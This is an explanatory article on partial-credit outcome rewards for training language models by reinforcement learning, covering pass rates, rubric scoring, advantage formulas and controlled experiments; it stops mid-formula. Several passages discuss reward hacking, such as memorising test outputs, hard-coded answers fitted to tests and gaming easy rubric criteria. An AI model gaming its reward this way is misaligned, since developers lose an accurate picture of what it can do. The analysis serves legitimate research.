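# Partial-credit outcome rewards: test pass rates, graded answers and rubric scores in training language models

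## How an answer can earn part of a reward

Partial-credit outcome rewards are scoring rules for training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a program or a second model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For questions with a checkable answer, developers often use a binary reward, which is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for any other. A partial-credit reward can also take values in between. Code may earn part of the reward for passing some of its tests, a numerical answer for being close to the correct value, and medical advice for meeting some items on a checklist. In each case, the answer is scored once, after it is finished.

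A programming problem might have ten unit tests, small checks that run a program on a given input and examine the result. If a model writes a program that passes eight of them, the program earns 0 under a binary reward, the same as one that crashes on every input. Under a pass-rate reward, which is the fraction of tests passed, it earns 0.8. Only a program that passes all ten earns 1 under either rule.

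### Resolution and timing

A reward's resolution is the number of values it can take. Its timing is how often it arrives while the model works. The binary reward in the example has two values and the pass-rate reward has eleven, but both are outcome rewards because they arrive once, after the program is complete. A process reward differs in timing because it scores individual steps of the reasoning.

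*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the training algorithm GRPO, describes both outcome and process rewards. With an outcome reward, a scoring model gives each answer one score at the end, and every token (a word or fragment of a word) receives the same credit, however many values the score can take. With a process reward, the scoring model rates each step, and a token's credit is the sum of the normalised ratings from its own step onward. If a solution has two good steps followed by a bad one, its opening therefore receives more credit than its ending.

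Researchers can change how finely a reward is graded without changing when it is given. In one experiment, *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) switched the reward for a question-answering model from exact match, which is binary, to token-level F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. The rest of the setup stayed the same, and the score still came at the end. Because the reward was now graded, the critic, a network that predicts the final reward from a half-finished answer, estimated an expected score instead of the probability of a correct answer.

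The phrase "partial credit" is also used for rewards given for parts of the reasoning. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) describes a process reward, which rewards each segment of the reasoning for its progress along a reference solution. With such a reward, a model that reaches many intermediate points but never finishes could receive more reward than a model that solves the problem by another route. To prevent this, the method gives full credit for any intermediate point that later progress has made obsolete, so that the best possible behaviour is the same as under a plain outcome reward.

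Partial-credit outcome rewards fall between binary outcome rewards and process rewards. They distinguish more levels of quality than binary rewards, but both are given only after the answer is complete.

### Pass rates, closeness and rubrics

The pass-rate reward has the simplest formula. If a program passes k of a problem's K tests,

pass-rate reward = k / K

and the binary reward is 1 when k = K and 0 otherwise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, use these two definitions side by side, along with a variant that gives harder tests more weight. The resolution depends on how many tests somebody has written. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, released, has 7.7 tests per problem on average, so a pass rate on it would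 move in steps of roughly an eighth.

A closeness reward falls as the distance between the given answer and the correct one grows. Jha and Kumar (2026), in *CADENCE*, a method for training a small model with the help of a larger one, use this version for a numerical answer g when the correct answer is c:

closeness = 1 / (1 + |g − c| / max(|c|, 1))

The formula scores a numerical answer by its distance from the correct one, and answers that are not numbers get 0. If the correct answer is 200, then 190 scores about 0.95, while 0 and 400 both score 0.5 because they are equally far from 200. A small slip in the reasoning can produce an answer that is far from the correct one. Jha and Kumar multiply the closeness of a wrong answer by a separate weight, which lets them set how much a near miss earns relative to a correct answer.

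A reward can also measure closeness for answers that aren't single numbers. Token-level F1 does this for short texts, and *Ortho2CAD* (2026) does it for solid objects. Its model looks at engineering drawings and writes a program that builds the part. The reward is the volume that the built and correct solids share, divided by the total volume they cover together. This score, too, can be computed only after the whole program has run.

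For answers that no test or number can settle, developers write a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. A judge, which is usually another language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the standard formula, where w is the weight of a criterion and m is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it does not:

rubric reward = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

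Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls (errors the response should avoid) 0.9.

With one criterion of each type, the total weight is 2.9. A response that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall, but misses the important and optional criteria, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or about 0.66. A response that misses the essential criterion but meets the other three gets the same score. In any weighted sum, meeting some criteria can make up for missing others.

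Pitfalls can enter the formula in two ways. Gunjal and colleagues phrase them positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so that avoiding the error adds to the score. An empty response to the four-criterion rubric avoids misinformation and so could earn 0.9 / 2.9, about 0.31, for saying nothing. The other way is a negative weight for committing the error. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives that version:

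rubric reward = (sum of the weights, positive and negative, of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights only), limited to the range 0 to 1

Here an empty response earns 0, and a response that makes all three good points but commits the error earns (2.0 − 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.55. The denominator excludes the negative weight because otherwise a faultless response would score 2.0 / 1.1, or about 1.82, instead of 1. *RAR^2* (2026) uses the same denominator without the limits, so a bad enough response can score below zero, whereas the limits give all such responses a 0.

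Some systems have the judge score the response against the whole rubric at once, rather than combining scores for each criterion. In Gunjal and colleagues' version, called implicit aggregation, the judge gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

The rubric formula includes the other rules for scoring programs as special cases. As Gunjal and colleagues point out, a binary reward is a rubric with one criterion of weight 1, "the answer is correct". A pass-rate reward is a rubric with K criteria of equal weight, where running the program replaces the judge. Rubrics can also serve as process rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes systems that split a reasoning trace into steps and apply criteria to each one. But if the judge reads the finished response and the model receives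 one total, the reward is an outcome reward, even when a criterion mentions a reasoning step.

### From a score to a change in the model

A score affects the model through a policy-gradient update, a small change to the model's parameters that makes some answers more likely and others less likely.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. These form a rollout group.
2. The reward rule scores each answer.
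3. The algorithm subtracts an average from each score. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each reward r with the mean of its group and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

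GRPO advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more answers per prompt than older methods needed, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer only with the others in its group:

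RLOO advantage = r − mean reward of the other answers

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued for using REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) to train language models. Since the reward comes only when the answer is complete, they treat the whole answer, rather than each token, as one action. Leaving an answer's own reward out of the average keeps the estimated direction of improvement unbiased. In a group of N answers, an answer's RLOO advantage is its reward minus the group mean, multiplied by N / (N − 1), which is close to 1 when the group is large. The main difference between the two methods is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which stretches small differences in reward and shrinks large ones.

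The table works this through for four programs that a model might write for the ten-test problem.

| Tests passed | Binary reward | GRPO advantage, binary | Pass-rate reward | GRPO advantage, pass rate | RLOO advantage, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | +1.73 | 1.0 | +1.18 | +0.53 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.8 | +0.59 | +0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.5 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0.1 | −1.47 | −0.67 |

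The update makes the program that passes eight tests more likely under the pass-rate reward, whereas the binary reward makes it less likely, by exactly as much as the program that passes one. The pass-rate increase also applies to the tokens that contain the program's mistake and to any reasoning the model wrote before the code. If no program in the group passed every test, all the binary rewards would be 0, and so would all the advantages. The model would learn nothing from such a group, which is called a zero-variance group.

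### How programming contests score partial solutions

Programming contests for people have long used both all-or-nothing and partial-credit scoring. The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams of three, is all-or-nothing. Under its 2026 World Finals rules, judges accept or reject each submission, so a program that passes eight tests out of ten is rejected. A team's rank under these rules depends on how many problems it has solved, and ties go to the team with the least total time. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025) give every problem equal value and add 20 penalty minutes for each incorrect submission on a problem that the team later solves.

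The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) gives partial credit. Its *Contest Rules* for 2025 divide each 100-point task into subtasks with different constraints on their inputs, so a correct but slow algorithm can earn the points for subtasks with smaller inputs. A subtask's score is normally the lowest score on any of its tests, and the task's score is the sum of its subtask scores.

The IOI's rule is stricter than a pass rate. It gives points for complete solutions to easier versions of the problem, whereas a pass rate gives credit for any passed test, whatever the reason the program passed it. Suppose the ten tests belong to two subtasks of five tests each, worth 40 and 60 points, with no partial marks on a single test. A program that fails only two tests, both in the 60-point subtask, gets 40 points. A program that fails one test in each subtask gets nothing, although it has the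 same pass rate of 0.8.

The training reward need not follow a contest's scoring. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) prepared models for both contests. They trained only one of the models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less.

### Measuring success, and three questions

The usual measure of a trained model's programming ability is binary as well. It is called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is fully correct (k now counts attempts, not tests). Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling n programs for a problem, counting the c programs that pass every test, and computing

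pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the sample are all failures. With 2 full passes among 10 programs, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78. An earlier benchmark, APPS, also reported the percentage of tests passed. Chen and colleagues declined to use that figure; they observed that it was there only to reduce noise, because so few programs had been fully correct.

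When a model is trained on one measure and tested on another, the first question about partial credit is whether it helps the model learn more. A model that always passes eight tests out of ten has an average pass rate of 0.8. A model that passes all ten half the time and none the other half has an average of 0.5, but it is the only one of the two that ever solves the problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers the simplest case, which is whether an output that satisfies one of two constraints should receive 0.5 or 0.

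Partial credit may be easier to exploit through reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. The IOI's rules treat a human form of this as cheating: working out the hidden test data and submitting a program adapted to those particular tests, if it would do significantly worse on an equivalent set. With ten tests, a pass-rate reward gives a program 0.1 for each memorised output, whereas a binary reward gives it nothing unless it has memorised the outputs for all the tests it cannot solve honestly. A rubric can be exploited in a similar way, because a response can make up for failing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones.

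Partial credit affects the reasoning before an answer only indirectly, because the update reinforces every token of a high-scoring response. The score itself depends on the answer alone, so sound reasoning with one slip and a shortcut that happens to pass eight of ten tests can both earn 0.8.

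## What the mathematics predicts about learning from partial credit

A model learns nothing from a zero-variance group, so the first argument for partial credit depends on how often such groups occur. Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem completely, and it writes N independent answers. All of them are right with probability p^N, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N. Under a binary reward, then,

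chance of a zero-variance group = p^N + (1 − p)^N

For a hard problem with p = 0.01 and a group of 16 answers, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.99^16, or about 0.85. The model gets no update from about 85% of its groups, even though it can sometimes solve the problem. At p = 0.5, only about 3 groups in 100,000 have zero variance.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the same formula and show that groups with very few successes produce small updates too. If c of the N answers are correct, the size of the GRPO update is √(c(N − c)) / N multiplied by a term for how much the right and wrong answers differ. The square-root factor is largest when half the answers are correct. In their simplest model of a problem with a 5% success rate, the average update from groups of eight is about half that from very large groups, and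 reaching 95% of the large-group update takes groups of 69. For a set of about 216,000 maths problems with known success rates, they estimate that 44% of groups of eight answers would have zero variance.

Developers can also deal with ties through dynamic sampling, which keeps generating answers until the group has at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of answers as 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that an answer succeeds. This is about 10 when p = 0.1 and about 100 when p = 0.01. Partial credit requires fewer answers, because answers that all fail can still have different scores.

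### How partial credit breaks a tie

Suppose a group contains four programs with pass rates of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. All four binary rewards are 0, so the group has no effect. The pass rates have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of about 0.327, which gives these advantages:

| Pass rate | GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage if all scores are divided by ten | RLOO advantage | RLOO advantage if all scores are divided by ten |
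|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.70 | −0.070 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.003 |
| 0.8 | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.37 | +0.037 |
| 0.8 | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.37 | +0.037 |

Dividing every score by ten also divides the standard deviation by ten, so the GRPO advantages stay the same. GRPO can therefore turn a trivial difference into a large update. If three programs pass 80 of 100 tests and a fourth passes 81, the fourth gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed every test and the other three had failed every test. RLOO would give it an advantage of 0.01 in the first case and 1 in the second. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's scaling may explain why pass-rate rewards sped up early learning more under GRPO than under RLOO.

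Binary rewards have a similar problem. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a lone correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, even if the model reached it by luck. That answer is at least fully correct, whereas a pass-rate reward can give the large advantage to a failed answer that passes more tests than the others in its group.

### How much information a score carries

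A second argument for partial credit is that a graded score can carry more information than a binary one. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no result when both outcomes are equally likely. A binary reward carries at most 1 bit per answer on average, and it carries that much only when p = 0.5. At p = 0.01, failure is so predictable that the average is about 0.08 bits.

With K equally weighted tests, a pass rate can take K + 1 values, so it can carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits of information, or about 3.5 bits for ten tests. It reaches that maximum only if a program is equally likely to pass any number of tests from zero to ten. If the tests always pass or fail together, the pass rate carries at most 1 bit, the same as a single pass/fail test.

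Unequal weights can raise the ceiling. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) notes that a rubric can have one reward level for each combination of criterion scores if no two combinations have the same total. The four-criterion rubric with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 has 16 combinations but only 14 different totals, because the essential criterion is worth as much as the important and optional ones together. Its ceiling is therefore about 3.8 bits. Four equal weights would give five totals and a ceiling of 2.3 bits.

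These are small amounts either way. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, used the 1-bit figure to explain why training a small add-on to a model worked as well as training all of the model's weights. A run with about 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers to each supplies at most 320,000 bits, and the smallest add-on had about 3 million parameters. A reward with eleven equally likely values would raise that ceiling to about 1.1 million bits.

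More bits about an answer need not be bits about full correctness. The pass rate already determines whether a program is a full pass, so its information splits into two parts:

information in the pass rate = information in whether the program is a full pass + (1 − p) × information in how many tests a failing program passes

In the ten-test problem with p = 0.01, if a failing program is equally likely to pass any number of tests from 0 to 9, the first part (whether the program passes every test) is 0.08 bits and the second (how many tests a failing program passes) is about 3.29 bits. Nearly all of the information therefore distinguishes one failure from another. It helps the model reach a full pass only if the failures with higher scores are also better starting points for a correct program. That can easily be false. A program that always prints the most common output might pass eight tests,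 while a correct algorithm with a formatting mistake in its last line passes none. A high pass rate may also mean only that most of the tests are easy.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay about how little information reinforcement learning supplies per unit of computation, considers partial credit as a remedy. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits of information, but according to the essay, a model probably couldn't extract more than a few useful ones. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, argues that reinforcement learning still works well because its few bits are about success at the task, whereas most of the information in ordinary text prediction is about other things. If that is right, the extra bits from partial credit are worth having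 only when they are also about success at the task.

### When the two rewards favour different models

A policy gives the probability that a model writes each possible answer. Suppose that, on the same problem, policy A's answers pass every test 40% of the time and no tests otherwise, while policy B's answers always pass exactly 80% of the tests.

| | Average binary reward | Average pass-rate reward | pass@5 |
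|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Policy B | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only A ever solves the problem, so training on the binary reward favours A. Training on the pass rate favours B, and A would have to solve the problem more than 80% of the time to earn more than B under that reward.

The two rewards share an optimum if the model can learn to write only full passes. A policy that does this earns 1 under both, and no other policy does. So the rewards conflict when the model can't reach that optimum, perhaps because it is too weak, the training run is too short, or improving on one problem makes it worse at another. If a faulty test makes a full pass impossible, the binary reward is 0 for every policy, but the pass rate is still highest for the programs that pass the most tests.

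The partial-credit and binary rewards also agree at every stage if all failing programs get the same score m on every problem. The partial-credit reward then equals m + (1 − m) × the binary reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant changes neither the ranking of policies nor the GRPO advantages. Partial credit gets its extra signal from differences between the scores of failing programs, and those differences can also change the ranking.

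### The optimum under a penalty for change

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training does not destroy abilities the model already has. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the new probabilities differ from the old ones. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, restates a known result about this objective. If a policy could take any form, the best one would give each answer a probability proportional to

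probability under the starting model × exp(R / β)

where R is the answer's reward. A small β means a weak penalty. Between any two answers, the one with the higher reward gains by a factor of exp(difference in reward / β).

With β = 0.1, the difference between a full pass and an 80% solution is 0.2 under the pass-rate reward, so the full pass gains by a factor of e², or about 7. Under the binary reward the difference is 1, and the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The effect on a whole policy can be large. Suppose that the starting model writes only three kinds of program for a ten-test problem:

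| Tests passed | Share under the starting model | Best share under the pass-rate reward | Best share under the binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 19.8% | 99.6% |
| 8 | 30% | 80.2% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 69% | less than 0.1% | 0.3% |

Even with perfect training, a model given the pass-rate reward would still write an 80% solution four times out of five. A developer could correct this by reducing β to 0.02, which gives a full pass the same 22,000-fold gain over an 80% solution, but this would also weaken the protection of the model's other behavior.

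The formula describes where training would end if it ran perfectly, not whether the model can get there. In this example, only 1% of the starting model's programs pass every test, so about 85% of groups of 16 would have zero variance under the binary reward. Learning therefore starts more slowly with the binary reward, even though its optimum is better. The formula also assumes that the reward isn't rescaled, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in effect changes the balance between reward and penalty from one prompt to the next.

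Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy under a binary reward approaches the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which keep their original proportions. The pass-rate reward has the same limit, since only full passes get the top score. With no penalty (β = 0), every policy that produces only full passes is equally good, including one that always repeats the same program. Dymetman argues that real models, which cannot represent the ideal policy exactly, tend to collapse onto a few correct answers as β shrinks. Grading the failures does not prevent this, because all full passes still score 1.

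### Potential-based shaping and the final score

Reinforcement learning has an older theory about adding rewards during training to guide a learner without changing what it should finally do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied this practice, called reward shaping, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Careless shaping can reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal and no penalty for stepping away, it can collect more reward by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal.

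Ng and colleagues' solution starts from a potential Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text written so far. Leaving out the discount that some tasks apply to later rewards, the bonus for one step is

shaping bonus = Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

If the potential goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.8 and finally back to 0, the bonuses are +0.3, +0.5 and −0.8, which sum to zero. In general, the intermediate potentials cancel and the total bonus is Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The first state is the prompt, which is the same for every answer. So if the final potential is also the same for every answer, shaping adds the same constant to all of them and doesn't change which policies are best.

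*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that in tasks that end, the leftover term must not depend on what the agent did. Setting the potential of every final state to zero is enough to ensure this. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the task, adding a reward for moving between states that is not based on a potential can make a worse policy optimal, unless the added reward only rescales the original one.

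A terminal partial score breaks the condition. The pass-rate reward is the binary reward plus a bonus for each failing program, equal to its pass rate. The bonus arrives at the end, so no later step can cancel it, and its size depends on the program. For a program that passes 80% of its tests, the bonus acts like a potential that is still 0.8 in the final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a nonzero final potential biases the total reward and can change the optimal policy. In the example of the two policies, the bonus adds 0.8 to every program from B and nothing to any program from A, which reverses the ranking of the policies.

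Setting the final potential to zero would restore the guarantee, but all failed attempts would again have the same total reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes this point about tasks with a reward only at the goal. Its method deliberately leaves the final potentials non-zero, giving up the guarantee to learn faster. A developer who trains on pass rates makes the same trade. The optimum may well stay the same, as it does when the model can learn to write only programs that pass every test, but the theorem no longer ensures it.

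### Reward variance and the speed of learning

The trade can be worth making because a reward that ranks answers correctly may still be a poor one to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward's accuracy from its variance. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs it orders correctly. Reward variance is how much its scores vary across the answers the current model is likely to write. A reward can order every pair correctly and still give almost the same score to everything the model produces.

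They prove that low reward variance makes learning slow, however accurate the reward is. In idealised training with exact gradients and very small steps, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each answer, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair of answers in the wrong order, so long as the inaccurate reward gives a high score to one good answer.

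The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. They used a separate reward model as the true reward, in place of human judgment. They then made a compressed copy of it, which ranked answers identically but with smaller gaps between their scores, and trained five less accurate reward models. After they put all the rewards on a common scale, the compressed copy had a variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the less accurate models. Training on the copy raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one less accurate model worked better than the true reward. With longer training, though, the gains from inaccurate rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall because of reward hacking.

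High variance was not sufficient either. Razin and colleagues compared four publicly available reward models. Training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most but did not raise the true reward the most, because the model was inaccurate.

Their theory applies to both binary and partial-credit rewards, and under it the better reward depends on the stage of training. In the ten-test problem with p = 0.01 and failing programs spread evenly from 0 to 9 passes, the variance is about 0.01 under the binary reward and 0.085 under the pass rate. If the model improves to p = 0.5 and its failing programs all pass eight tests, the variance is 0.25 under the binary reward, the highest possible for any reward between 0 and 1, and 0.01 under the pass rate. Partial credit should therefore help most while full passes are rare, and could slow learning once they are common. This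 applies most directly to RLOO, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group and would compute the same advantages from either reward in the second case.

### When averaging cancels a judge's errors

A unit test normally gives the same verdict each time it runs on the same program. A judge can make mistakes, and a rubric reward adds up many of its verdicts. Bhattarai and colleagues calculate what happens if the error on each criterion is independent of the others, with an average of zero and a variance of τ²:

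error variance of the rubric reward = τ² / M_eff

M_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

M_eff is the effective number of criteria. Ten criteria of equal weight count as ten, so the typical error (the square root of the variance) falls to about a third of the error for one criterion. If one criterion has weight 10 and the other nine have weight 1, the ten count as only 3.3, because most of the error comes from the heavy criterion.

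Bhattarai and colleagues add that systematic or correlated errors do not average away. For K equally weighted criteria whose errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the formula becomes

error variance = τ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

The variance cannot fall below ρτ², however large K gets. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies the same algebra to panels of evaluators and expresses it as an effective number, K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ). Twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones. Their random noise still averages out, so the panel's verdict is steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased. At a correlation of 0.3, ten criteria count as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of criteria can count as more than 3.3.

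When one judge marks every criterion, its errors may be correlated. For example, a confident tone may lead the judge to wrongly mark several criteria as met in the same response. Errors do more harm when they favour some responses in a group over others. If the judge raises every score by the same amount, the increase disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group average.

Having the judge score a solution again helps only with random errors. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers had a judge score each of ten fixed solutions ten times, and its verdicts on the criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. With so little randomness, most of such a judge's mistakes will recur every time it scores the same solution.

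*RAR^2* uses repeated verdicts to decide which criteria to keep. If q is the probability that the judge passes a given response on a criterion, the variance of the verdicts across a group is

variance of the verdicts = variance of q between responses + average of q(1 − q)

The first term measures stable differences between responses, and the second measures the judge's inconsistency. For two responses with q = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the terms are 0.16 and 0.09. With q = 0.6 and q = 0.4, they are 0.01 and 0.24, so almost all the variation in verdicts is noise. The method drops criteria that are unlikely to be reliable enough. It cannot detect a judge that consistently scores the wrong response higher, because that error counts as a stable difference.

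Noise matters for training when it changes the sign of an advantage, because the update then makes a worse-than-average response more likely. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) calculates how often GRPO gets the sign right when the judge's errors are independent. For a response whose true reward lies one standard deviation from the average of a group of 16, the sign is right about 85% of the time if the errors have the same variance as the true rewards, and about 70% of the time if they have four times that variance. Most responses lie closer to the average, so their signs are wrong more often.

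When all responses in a group are equally good, any differences between their scores come from judge error. A judge that gave them all the same score would produce a zero-variance group and no update. With a noisy rubric score, GRPO divides the errors by their standard deviation, so it trains on them as strongly as on real differences in quality.

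## Controlled experiments on the share of unit tests passed

Researchers can check whether a pass-rate reward helps by training the same model twice on the same problems and changing only the reward. Li and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind and found no lasting gain from pass rates. Other experiments found gains, but mostly with modified pass-rate rewards or on problems the model could not solve at first.

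### The same training run with two rewards

Li and colleagues trained three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not. The training set had 3,521 problems from LeetCodeDataset and LiveCodeBench, and the test set had 403 newer problems. Each run lasted 768 updates, and for each update the model wrote 16 programs for each of 64 problems. There was no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and every setting except the reward stayed the same.

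The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with one attempt (pass@1) and with sixteen (pass@16).

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
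| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With one attempt, the pass-rate and binary rewards gave almost the same result in three comparisons, and the pass-rate reward did 2.2 points worse in the fourth. With sixteen attempts, the pass-rate reward did about 2 points worse in all four. In the first comparison, the pass-rate run improved faster early on, but the binary run caught up.

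The pass@16 losses are consistent but small. In the first comparison, the model trained on the binary reward solved 15 test problems that the other model missed, and missed 8 that the other model solved. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. The four comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same test problems. The results are stronger evidence that rewarding pass rates did not help than that it did harm.

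The two runs also learned to solve nearly the same training problems. Both solved 2,650 of them and both failed 774, an agreement of 97%. The binary run alone solved 52, and the pass-rate run alone solved 45. If partial credit helped a model learn to solve problems that are too hard for a binary reward, the second number should be much larger than the first.

Li and colleagues then tried two reward variations on the first model. One gave harder tests more weight, imitating the reward used for Xiaomi's MiMo model, and reached 40.4% at pass@1 and 55.3% at pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512, and reached 40.6% and 57.8%, nearly the same as the binary reward alone.

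### Which way the updates point

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that a problem's tests tend to pass or fail together, which would make the pass rate nearly binary. Among the groups that produced any update, 77.5% contained at least three different pass rates, and 47.2% of the programs in those groups passed some tests but not all. Since the pass rate did supply extra signal, they examined whether that signal pointed towards correct programs.

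1. They took a copy of the model from early in a pass-rate run and selected problems for which none of its 16 programs passed every test.
2. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, write solutions, and kept a problem only if one of them passed every test. This left 392 problems, each with a correct reference program.
3. For each problem, they applied one small GRPO update computed from the pass rates of the 16 failing programs.
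4. They measured how much the update changed the log-probability that the model would write the reference program.

The changes were mostly close to zero. When the researchers added a correct program (a rewritten version of the reference) to each group and repeated the update, the probability of the reference rose noticeably more under both rewards. In this test, the update moved the model towards a correct program mainly when the group already contained one.

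The total is near zero because larger effects cancel out. For 20 randomly chosen problems, Li and colleagues applied the update from each failing program separately. In many groups, some programs' updates made the reference more likely and others made it less likely.

They then used DeepSeek-R1 as a judge to compare each failing program with the reference. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on a shortcut fitted to the tests, such as hard-coded answers.

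Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both fixable programs and programs with a wrong approach. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring program with a wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring fixable one. In 225 of all 392 groups (57.4%), at least one program with a wrong approach had a positive advantage while at least one fixable program had a negative one. An update from such a group makes the wrong approach more likely and the fixable program less likely.

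One of their examples is a problem that gives a grid of integers and asks, for each cell, for the remainder when the product of all the other cells is divided by 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied the whole grid into one integer and then divided it by each cell. It passed 84% of the tests before the integers became too large to handle within the time limit. Another program was closer to the reference solution but contained a logical error, so it passed fewer tests and received a lower advantage.

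The 57.4% figure depends heavily on the judge and its instructions. The original instructions included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced the judge's labels. When Li and colleagues left the pass rate out, the share of groups with conflicting updates fell to 41.9%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, that share was between 21.5% and 26.6% under four sets of instructions. The share of groups in which a wrong approach outscored every fixable program varied less, from 28.8% to 37.4% across all the variations.

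The update test uses only one reference program per problem, so it would miss an update that made a different correct program more likely. It also covers only groups without a full pass. It can explain why partial credit added so little in those groups, but not why pass@16 fell, because a binary reward gives no update in those groups.

### When easy tests outnumber hard ones

In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how far easy tests dominate the pass rate. They define a test's difficulty by ρ, the share of the model's programs that pass it, and count a test as easy if ρ is over 80%. For 53% of the problems in TACO, a set of programming problems, more than 90% of the tests were already easy for Qwen3-8B before training.

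If test j has weight wⱼ and a program's score is the total weight of the tests it passes, the average score in a group is

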